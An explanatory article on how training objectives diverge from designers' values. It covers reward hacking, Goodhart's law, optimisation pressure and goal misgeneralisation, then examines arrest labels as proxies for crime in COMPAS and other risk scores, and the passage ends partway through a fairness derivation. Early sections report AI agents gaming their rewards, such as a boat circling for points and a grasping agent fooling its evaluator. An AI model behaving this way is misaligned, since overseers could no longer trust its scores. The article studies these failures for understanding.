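# How learned systems fail when their training objective leaves out part of what their designers value

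## What a training objective is and what it stands for

A learned system is a computer program that acquires its behaviour from data or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Its designers define what counts as doing well with a training objective, a quantity that a computer can calculate and that training raises or lowers. This quantity is usually a proxy for the true objective, which is everything the designers value about the outcome, whether or not anyone can measure it. Proxy misspecification is a difference between the two that changes which behaviour ranks best, so that a system can score very well while doing something nobody wanted.

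The best-known small example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by the researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. It describes an agent (a program that chooses actions) that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that bring reward. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track,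 yet the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Training worked in the narrow sense that the score went up. Finishing the race was an omitted value, meaning something the designers cared about that was not part of the proxy. An omitted value affects training only through its correlation with the proxy, and in the lagoon there was no correlation. Researchers use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming for scoring well on the proxy through behaviour the designers did not want. Many proxies work well enough, and Rudner and Toner (2021) observe in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that machine learning has made much of its greatest progress on tasks where such proxies are readily available. For instance, the number of errors on a fixed set of images is a good enough proxy for the ability to recognise any image correctly.

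### Where the objective comes from

In prediction tasks, the objective comes from labels and a loss function. A label is the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict, such as a "spam" mark on an email or, in criminal risk scores, a new arrest. The loss function computes a penalty from each prediction and its label. Under the common logarithmic loss, a 90 percent forecast of an event that happened receives a penalty of 0.11, and a 10 percent forecast receives 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in small steps to reduce the total penalty over all the examples. The penalty depends only on the prediction and the recorded label, so a mistaken label counts as much as a correct one.

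When the system acts instead of predicting, designers often write the reward by hand. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. Lifting and placing a block is difficult, and the agent instead flipped the red block upside down, which also raises its bottom face. According to the paper, a fuller reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions seem obvious in hindsight.

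People can recognise many outcomes that they cannot write down. For these, designers use a reward model, which scores another model's outputs and is trained on people's choices of the better of two outputs. The gap between the two scores usually determines the predicted choice. Equal scores mean even odds, while a gap of one means that people should prefer the higher-scoring output about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of three about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices, and the main system is then trained on the scores as it would be on a hand-written objective. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned a backflip from hundreds of human judgements between pairs of videos, without anyone having to define a backflip. But the reward model learns from raters' choices, which can be wrong. In a grasping task that Krakovna and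 colleagues describe, the agent learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it.

### From values to behaviour

A measure, a body of training data and a learning process stand between what designers value and what the system finally does. Rudner and Toner distinguish three specifications. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that matches the designers' wishes completely, the design specification is the proxy they build in, and the revealed specification is the system's behaviour in use. Their example is a robot that should move a mug within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification might reward distance from other objects and penalize slowness and putting the mug in the wrong place. It would not penalize a robot that put the mug in the right place on time but set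 it down hard enough to crack it.

Amazon's tool for rating job applicants' résumés from one to five stars is a real case that also shows losses at later steps. The company presumably wanted strong candidates, but personnel files don't record strength, so the tool measured how closely applicants resembled people Amazon had already hired. This replaced candidates' strength with past recruiters' judgement of it. The training data were the résumés of those earlier hires, so good applicants whom recruiters had rejected could not appear as successes. The hires also had a marked gender disparity, which the model learned as a pattern, and it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers noticed after several months. Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice.

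Care helps at the first step, though perhaps only up to a point. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases implicit, so specifying them completely is infeasible even for a learner with unlimited data and computing power. The argument is persuasive, but it does not show that every incomplete objective ranks the wrong behaviour best, and the image classifiers suggest that many do not.

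The last step, from data to behaviour, can lose part of what the designers value even when the measure and the data are both sound. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that two settings of a model's parameters can do equally well on the training data but differ on new cases. Which one training produces depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from.

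### Goodhart's law

The observation that measures deteriorate under use predates modern machine learning. Most writers on the subject cite it as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for some measure of the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that had become targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Goodhart describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Part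 of the pattern might have appeared even without such pressure, since the measure with the best record probably owed some of that record to luck.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes it in connection with examinations.

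Goodhart's claim is that a relationship between two quantities tends to fail when someone uses one of them to control the other. Strathern's claim is about the measure alone, and it is a rule rather than a tendency. Read literally, the rule is too strong, because examination marks can still carry some information about pupils after schools begin to teach to the examination. Neither claim implies that pursuing the measure makes things worse, since a central bank could lose its guide to inflation without causing any inflation.

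Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, seems to have been the first to make that further claim. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples is a teaching programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors responded by teaching the answers to particular test questions. In another example, police departments were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, according to the account Campbell relied on, some that the burglar had not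 committed.

In all of these cases, people changed their behaviour because they knew about the target. The boat agent didn't need to know about its target, because its training process kept whatever scored well. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a broader definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Only one of the paper's four variants requires a second party with aims of its own.

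### Optimisation pressure

How much harm an imperfect proxy does depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a procedure selects behaviour for a high proxy score. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when a task is slightly misspecified, a weak algorithm may never find the loophole and so end up close to what the designers intended, while a very good one finds it.

The simplest way to control the amount of optimization pressure is best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs from a system, scores each with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the system. There is no selection when n is one, and the pressure grows as n increases.

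To compare best-of-n with methods that change the system itself, researchers use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far a trained system's behaviour has moved from its starting behaviour. For each possible output, divide its new probability by its old one and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms, giving each output its new probability as its weight. If p is the old probability of an output y and q the new one, the formula is

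KL = Σ q(y) × ln[q(y)/p(y)],

and it gives zero when nothing has changed.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) work through a very simple example in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose a system produces output A half the time and output B the other half, and the proxy scores B higher. Best-of-n returns A only if all n draws are A, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With two draws, the share of B rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the KL divergence is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13.

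| Draws (n) | Share of B | KL divergence | ln n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.69 | 3.62 |

The formula in the last column is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, as Beirami and colleagues proved, though much of the literature gives it as exact. Here the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, because the system can do no more than return B every time. The formula is close to the true value when every output is very improbable and n is not too large.

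Reinforcement learning changes the system, and designers commonly use KL divergence to limit how far it drifts from the starting model. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes, they multiply this divergence by a weight β and subtract the result from the reward. The best behaviour under this trade-off gives each output its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β therefore means more optimization pressure. If outputs A and B start out equally likely, and A earns 0 and B earns 1, a β of 1 gives B a share of 73 percent and a β of 0.25 gives it 98 percent.

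KL divergence measures how far a system has moved from its starting point, not whether the move was an improvement. The new behaviour may be what the designers wanted, or it may only score well on the proxy. Overoptimisation occurs when further gains on the proxy lower performance on the true objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how this develops when the proxy is a reward model.

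### A wrong objective, or a right one wrongly learned

The boat's objective was misspecified, but a system can also learn the wrong thing from a correct objective, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues demonstrate it with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated three-dimensional world, in an order it could not know at the start. Only visits in the correct order earned reward. During training, a second bot visited the spheres in the correct order, so the agent could reliably earn reward by following it. The researchers then replaced this bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it and accumulated negative reward, even though its inputs included that reward.

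The agent still steered competently round obstacles, and Shah and colleagues make such competence part of their definition. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as an ordinary breakdown. Their definition requires the agent's behaviour to fit the wrong goal and not the intended one, but it does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

Misspecification and misgeneralisation can look the same from outside, because in both cases the system scores well in training and then skilfully does something nobody wanted. One way to tell them apart is to check the score during the bad behaviour. The circling boat was outscoring human players, so its objective was at fault, whereas the sphere agent was losing points because of what it had learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates misgeneralisation with an agent that learned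 to collect a coin which always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its score there would show that this fault also lay in what the agent had learned, since it was no longer collecting the coin.

Outside such games the check is harder, because it needs a trustworthy score in the situation where the system went wrong. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) depends on an accurate reward in the situations that separate the true goal from its look-alike, and acknowledges that in practice the reward may be misspecified in those situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can be present at once.

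Misspecified objectives and failures to generalise are harder to tell apart when a system is trained against a reward model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training from human feedback, treats over-optimisation as a problem of measurement and not of generalisation. This seems right for the system being trained, since it did raise the score it was trained to raise. But Krakovna and colleagues list poor generalisation among the reasons a reward model may be wrong. The reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons and can misjudge outputs unlike any of them. When it does, its failure to generalise gives the system trained against it a misspecified objective.

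## Arrests as a stand-in for crime in risk scores

Criminal risk scores use a simpler proxy than a reward model. They rank people by the predicted chance of an event in an official record, usually a new arrest or a missed court date. Judges and correctional agencies across the United States consult these scores when they decide whom to release before trial, what sentence to impose and how closely to supervise someone. These officials care about crime and flight, but many crimes never lead to an arrest, and most people who miss a hearing have not fled.

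### How a score is built

The best-known of these tools is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the American company Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed in 1998. It contains several scores. According to the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the general recidivism score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. Its main inputs are criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency.

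The guide also covers a second score, for violent recidivism, which is a weighted sum of five inputs. Northpointe based each weight on how strongly the input was associated with new violent offences in the company's data. A history of violence, a history of noncompliance and problems with work or education raise the score, while a higher current age and a higher age at first arrest lower it. In the guide's example, a 51-year-old man with five past arrests for violence and weapons offences, first arrested at 33, scores in the third of ten risk bands. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score in the eighth.

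These bands are deciles. Northpointe ranked the raw scores of a norm group (a reference sample of people in prison, in jail, on probation or on parole) and divided the ranking into ten roughly equal parts. In the combined norm group of 7,381 people, any general recidivism score above 0.2 falls in deciles 8 to 10, which count as high risk. Deciles 5 to 7 are medium and 1 to 4 are low. Someone in decile 8 therefore scores higher than about 70 percent of the norm group, but this does not mean they have a 70 or 80 percent chance of a new offence. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10 to 42 percent, depending on the tool.

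Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS-II Factsheet* (2019) gives a fuller account of a pretrial score from the same company. The data came from 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, who were assessed between 2005 and 2008 and later released. The county's pretrial service supervised most of them. Finding outcomes for the others required costly manual searches, so the researchers drew a random sample.

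The researchers began with 38 candidate variables, and the current version of the score uses eight:

- pending charges
- the type of the most serious current offence
- past jail sentences of more than 30 days
- past missed court dates
- new arrests or charges during earlier pretrial releases
- history of drug abuse
- time in the current community
- employment

The outcome is a missed court date or an arrest for a new felony while the defendant is on pretrial release, so the follow-up period lasts as long as the release does. As with the other scores, the researchers converted the results into deciles and then into low, medium and high risk, with half of all cases in the medium category.

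A common measure of accuracy for such scores is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the score ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Kent County score had an AUC of 0.67 after a correction for having been fitted to the same data, and the COMPAS guide lists values of around 0.7 for its recidivism scores. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, examined 16,303 probation cases and found that the rearrest rate rose with each score decile. These results show that the scores help predict future arrests, but the tests rely on official records, so they don't measure how well the scores predict crimes that the records miss.

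### Where the label departs from its target

Leaving wrongful arrests aside, the chance that a person is arrested again is the chance that they offend multiplied by the chance that offending leads to arrest. If offending is equally likely to lead to arrest for everyone, a score that predicts arrest understates crime but still ranks people correctly by their risk of offending. If that likelihood differs between people, the ranking can be wrong. Researchers call this label bias, meaning that the recorded outcome differs systematically from the true one.

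Take two groups of 1,000 people in which equally many reoffend, once each, but in which the police solve different shares of the offences.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 50% | 30% |
| People with a new arrest on record | 150 | 90 |
| Average risk according to a perfect arrest score | 15% | 9% |

A score that predicts arrest perfectly puts the risk at 15 percent for group A and 9 percent for group B, a ratio of 1.67, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend. A court that set its threshold at 12 percent and knew only the group averages would treat everyone in group A as risky and no one in group B. Checking the score against the arrest records would reveal no error, and collecting more records of the same kind would only confirm the two rates.

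A yes-or-no arrest label is most misleading about people who offend rarely. If each reoffender committed five offences, and their group's chance of arrest applied independently to each one, about 97 percent of the reoffenders in group A and 83 percent of those in group B would have at least one arrest. The ratio between the groups would fall from 1.67 to 1.16.

Bao and colleagues point out a different problem with missed court dates. The law allows pretrial detention to prevent flight, but the usual label counts every failure to appear. In surveys, people give reasons for missing court such as work, scheduling and transport, which are more common obstacles for poorer defendants. A separate COMPAS scale for failure to appear draws partly on unstable housing and transience, according to Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009). Such inputs may predict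 missed hearings well without identifying who intends to flee. A text reminder or free childcare at court could prevent many missed hearings but would do little to stop a planned escape. The Kent County outcome goes further by putting a single missed hearing in the same category as an arrest for a new felony.

Nobody can observe whether people who stay in jail until trial would have returned to court or committed a crime if the judge had released them, so the data contain no outcome for them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases receive a label. Suppose that 1,000 defendants look identical in the data, and that a judge detains 400 of them after hearing about threats that the data do not include. If half of those 400 would have had a new arrest, compared with 20 percent of the 600 whom the judge released, the true rate is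 32 percent. A score trained only on the released defendants would estimate it at 20 percent.

This error arises when judges act on information that the score lacks. If judges used only the recorded inputs and released at least some defendants of every kind, the released defendants would fairly represent all defendants with the same inputs. But judges also see defendants in person and hear from lawyers, so their decisions are unlikely to depend only on the recorded inputs. Stanford Law School reports that the developers of the Kent County score acknowledged that such selection affected their sample, and that their results might not apply to other places or other kinds of defendant.

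### The defence of violent arrests

The gap between arrests and actual offending varies by offence. Police discover many drug offences through their own patrols and stops, so drug arrests partly reflect where officers look. Police have much less discretion over violent crimes, so many researchers who test risk scores use arrests for violent offences, which they regard as the least biased measure available.

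Two other findings support this defence. In national surveys, the offenders described by victims of violent crime have roughly the same racial makeup as the people police arrest for those crimes. Several studies of violent offences known to the police also found that White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, the opposite of the bias critics of risk scores usually fear.

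Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested the defence on incident records that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept the about 3.5 million incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated the share that ended in arrest.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
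|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Much of the racial gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by White offenders, which lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

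Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places where more offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data are not enough to tell which is right. The researchers also used a regression to compare incidents that were alike in other recorded respects, such as the use of a weapon and whether the victim knew the offender. The estimated effect of the offender's race was small for assaults and larger for robberies. But the size and even the direction of the estimates changed with the mix of incidents in the sample, so no single number describes the effect of race on arrest.

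The defence is strongest for murder, where arrest rates are high and the racial gap is fairly small. For rape the gap is even smaller, but about three quarters of recorded offences led to no arrest. A score trained on arrests for any violent crime would therefore tend to underrate the risk from people likely to commit rape, compared with people equally likely to commit an aggravated assault. Place matters at least as much. Someone who commits a simple assault that the police know about is twice as likely to be arrested in the Nashville area as in Memphis, and a score trained on data from both places would treat that difference as a difference in risk.

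Some of the variation may come from record-keeping, since agencies that fail to report unsolved incidents would appear to have high arrest rates. The data also leave out crimes that nobody reported, and survey estimates that Fogliato and colleagues cite put the share of violent victimisations that victims reported to the police in 2019 at only about two in five. The results are good evidence against treating violent arrests as a uniform sample of violent crime, but they don't support the claim that violent arrest labels exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose. For robbery and assault, they suggest that the labels understate it.

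### Estimating the crimes that arrests miss

The results change when the comparison includes drug offences and drink-driving. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) examined four scores with public formulas. Two are from the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool. One predicts any new arrest, and the other predicts a new violent arrest. The remaining two scores are the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument and the British Offender Group Reconviction Scale.

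The researchers first calculated the scores for 10,000 people in court records from Harris County, Texas. They matched Black and White people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The Black people in these matched groups scored slightly higher, by 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each score's range.

But people with the same arrests may have committed different numbers of crimes. To estimate the difference, Zilka and colleagues used two national surveys to get arrest rates, meaning the share of offences that lead to arrest. In one survey, people report their own drug use, drug selling and driving under the influence, and in the other, victims report violent and property crime. Dividing a group's arrests by its arrest rate gives an estimate of its offences. If a group has 100 arrests for an offence that leads to arrest 10 percent of the time, it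 committed about 1,000 such offences, and 900 of them are missing from the arrest records.

The researchers randomly assigned these missing offences to people within each group, with a higher chance for those who had more arrests for that offence. They then matched people again, this time on the total of recorded and simulated offences.

| Score | Black–White gap, similar arrests | Black–White gap, similar estimated offending |
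|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.11 | 7.12 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.88 | 4.65 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.54 | 4.47 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.76 | 10.72 |

The gaps are percentages of each score's range. For the first score, which runs from 1 to 6, a gap of 7.12 percent is a little over a third of a point. That is small for one person, but it can change the outcome when a score is near a cut-off.

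This result is compatible with the higher arrest rates for White offenders that Fogliato and colleagues found. In the survey data, Black men were more likely than White men to be arrested for drug offences and driving under the influence. Zilka and colleagues suggest that these very common offences explain why the gap grew more for the general Public Safety Assessment score than for the violent one. Uneven arrest rates also affect the scores' inputs. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans who considered three past arrests a bad sign in a White man's record but not very informative in a Black man's, because police there constantly arrested Black men for trivial things.

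The direction of the gaps is more certain than their exact size. The simulation applied national arrest rates to one Texas county, and the figures in the table depend on assuming that people who already had an arrest record committed all the missing offences. The gap between Black and White people remained when the researchers varied this assumption, though it was usually somewhat smaller when they used data to estimate the share of missing offences committed by people with a record. For Hispanic people they found no consistent increase, but the data were too poor to support a conclusion. The study matched people on past offending, so it does not directly measure how well the scores predict future crime.

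### When more information makes a score worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding inputs to improve an inaccurate risk score can do harm when the label is biased. With an unbiased label and enough data, extra inputs should do no harm, because training can give a useless input a weight near zero.

If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person will probably commit fewer crimes in future too. But heavy policing makes a future arrest more likely, so a model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise the person's score when it should lower it.

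The general result compares two models that both learn to predict the proxy. One uses a set of existing inputs, and the other adds a new input. When the researchers measure each model's mean squared error against the true outcome, the difference is

error with the new input − error without it = G − 2C.

G is the amount by which the new input reduces the squared error in predicting the proxy, so it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the fuller model's prediction and the true outcome among people with the same existing inputs, and it is positive when the two tend to rise together. The new input makes predictions of the true outcome worse whenever C is less than half of G.

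This leads to a simple rule for models in which each unit of the new input changes the prediction by a fixed amount. Leaving the input out is guaranteed to help if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The rule misses some harmful inputs, because an input correlated with both in the same direction can still do damage if it predicts the proxy much better than the true outcome.

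Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' formulas for a simplified model show how large the effect can be. Crime, arrests and the intensity of policing are all scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Policing and criminal behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4. Suppose that the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Adding neighbourhood to a model that uses only past arrests reduces the squared error in predicting future arrests from 0.95 to 0.84, but raises the error in predicting future crime from 0.98 to 1.14. The fuller model therefore predicts crime less accurately than assigning everyone the average, which would give an error of 1.

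Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding inputs never makes the best prediction worse if the proxy equals the true outcome plus noise that is independent of all the inputs. A scale that reads slightly high or low at random, whoever steps on it, has this kind of noise. A constant chance of arrest for each crime would also be harmless, because inputs could then predict arrest only by predicting crime. The damage comes from inputs that affect whether a crime enters the record.

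Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The new arrests were real, but no data on actual reoffending existed, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted crime better when people in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, and the fuller model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest data alone could not show which assumption was correct, so choosing the inputs depended on knowing how policing and crime work in the area.

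The COMPAS questionnaire asks whether there is much crime in the person's neighbourhood. The answer may help predict arrests, but that is not enough to justify using it, because arrests are only a stand-in for crime. Leaving out the question would not make the score unbiased, because the score also uses past arrests, which depend partly on where a person has lived.

### COMPAS as a test dataset

Research on fairness in machine learning has often treated arrest labels as if they were accurate records of crime. Its most widely used test data come from the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, for a 2016 investigation into racial bias. ProPublica matched people screened in 2013 and 2014 to public criminal records by name and date of birth, and published the resulting files.

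Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found another problem, besides the use of arrests, in the file that researchers use to study reoffending within two years. ProPublica kept everyone it could follow for two years, but also kept people it had followed for less time if they had a new arrest. People screened after 1 April 2014 could therefore enter the file only if they had a new arrest. This added 998 people and raised the apparent two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent.

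The error affected some published statistics more than others. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the score marked as risky, so adding people with new arrests cannot change it. Barenstein found that the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the score marked as safe, also barely changed. But the error distorted the share of people marked as risky who went on to have a new arrest. Bao and colleagues add that the two-year period includes arrests after a defendant's case had closed, which makes it a poor test of risk before trial.

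Even a corrected file would still use arrest as its label. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a method that reduces racial differences in predicting rearrest may increase the differences in predicting reoffending. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in this research, credits the COMPAS files with drawing attention to the subject. It also repeats advice against using them to demonstrate new methods, because results taken out of context could mislead the wider debate on criminal justice.

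## What a risk score leaves out of a court's decision

If arrest records were a complete and accurate account of crime, a risk score trained on them would predict crime rather than arrests, but it would still cover only part of what a court has to decide.

Detention before trial takes away the liberty of someone who has not been convicted of the charge, whether or not the prediction was right. People can also lose their jobs, their homes or the care of their children. At sentencing, judges consider how much punishment the offender deserves, given the offence and the offender's blameworthiness. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) lists remorse and society's sense of just deserts alongside the chance of reoffending. Courts should also treat like cases alike, and they need to know whether something milder than jail, such as drug treatment, would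 lower the risk. A score that predicts only new offences leaves out all of these values.

A risk score leaves out some factors that the law requires a judge to consider. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge at a first hearing must consider a defendant's ties to the community as well as the risks of flight and new crime, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

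### Risk and the effect of the decision

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss a hearing if the court does not intervene. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that a court also needs to know what would happen if it did intervene. They consider the choice between cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit before going free, and release without it. If the outcome is a new arrest, there are four types of defendant.

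| Type | Without cash bail | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

A perfect risk score would rank defendants of the preventable and hopeless types together at the top, because both would be arrested again if the court did nothing. Bail prevents an arrest only for the preventable type, and it causes one for the backlash type.

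The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose a new arrest does 100 units of harm and imposing bail does 10. Defendant A has a 40 percent chance of a new arrest without bail and 35 percent with it, while defendant B has a 25 percent chance without bail and 10 percent with it. Bail prevents 5 units of expected harm from new arrests in A's case and 15 in B's, so it reduces total expected harm only for B, even though A has the higher risk score.

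Court records don't contain the harm figures used in such a calculation, so someone has to choose them. Imai and colleagues also allow for regret, an extra penalty for imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so researchers can only estimate its effect by comparing similar people who received different decisions.

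A high risk score may be a reason to offer someone help, but it does not show whether they would benefit. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in Johnson County that could show whether outreach does more for people at the highest risk than for people at medium risk. Each month a model ranked about 27,000 people who had been through the county jail in the past three years by risk, and a mobile crisis team received a list of 100 to contact. The researchers drew people from both the top fifth and the middle fifth of the ranking and randomly assigned them to the outreach or control group. The team did not know which fifth each person came from.

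### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known dispute about risk scores concerned equal treatment. It began when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica article, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. The article opens with two arrests for petty theft. An 18-year-old Black woman who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter received a score of 8 out of 10. A 41-year-old White man who had shoplifted tools, and had previous convictions for armed robbery, received a 3. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for another theft. The claim of bias depends on the article's statistics, because two cases picked with hindsight can't establish it.

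ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports these for 7,214 defendants. It counts a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
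| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been flagged. Among those who were arrested again, White defendants were far more likely than Black ones not to have been flagged. Northpointe rejected ProPublica's conclusion. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company objects that these error rates don't account for the two groups' different rates of reoffending. On the company's preferred measures, the scores were equally accurate for both groups. The last row of the table roughly supports this, since flagged defendants had about the same chance of a new arrest whatever their race.

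Northpointe complained that counting medium scores as flags inflated the errors, but when ProPublica counted only high scores, the ratio between the groups' false alarms rose to three to one. ProPublica wrongly concluded that a flagged White defendant is more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. It relied on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag raises the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 2.23 for White defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. But in ProPublica's own table, 63 percent of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59 percent of flagged White defendants, because Black defendants started from higher odds.

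### Why both sides' figures can be right

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no flag:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Its terms, applied to one group at a time, are as follows:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group with a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.
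- FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, which appear in the third and fourth rows of the table above.

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the score flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate.

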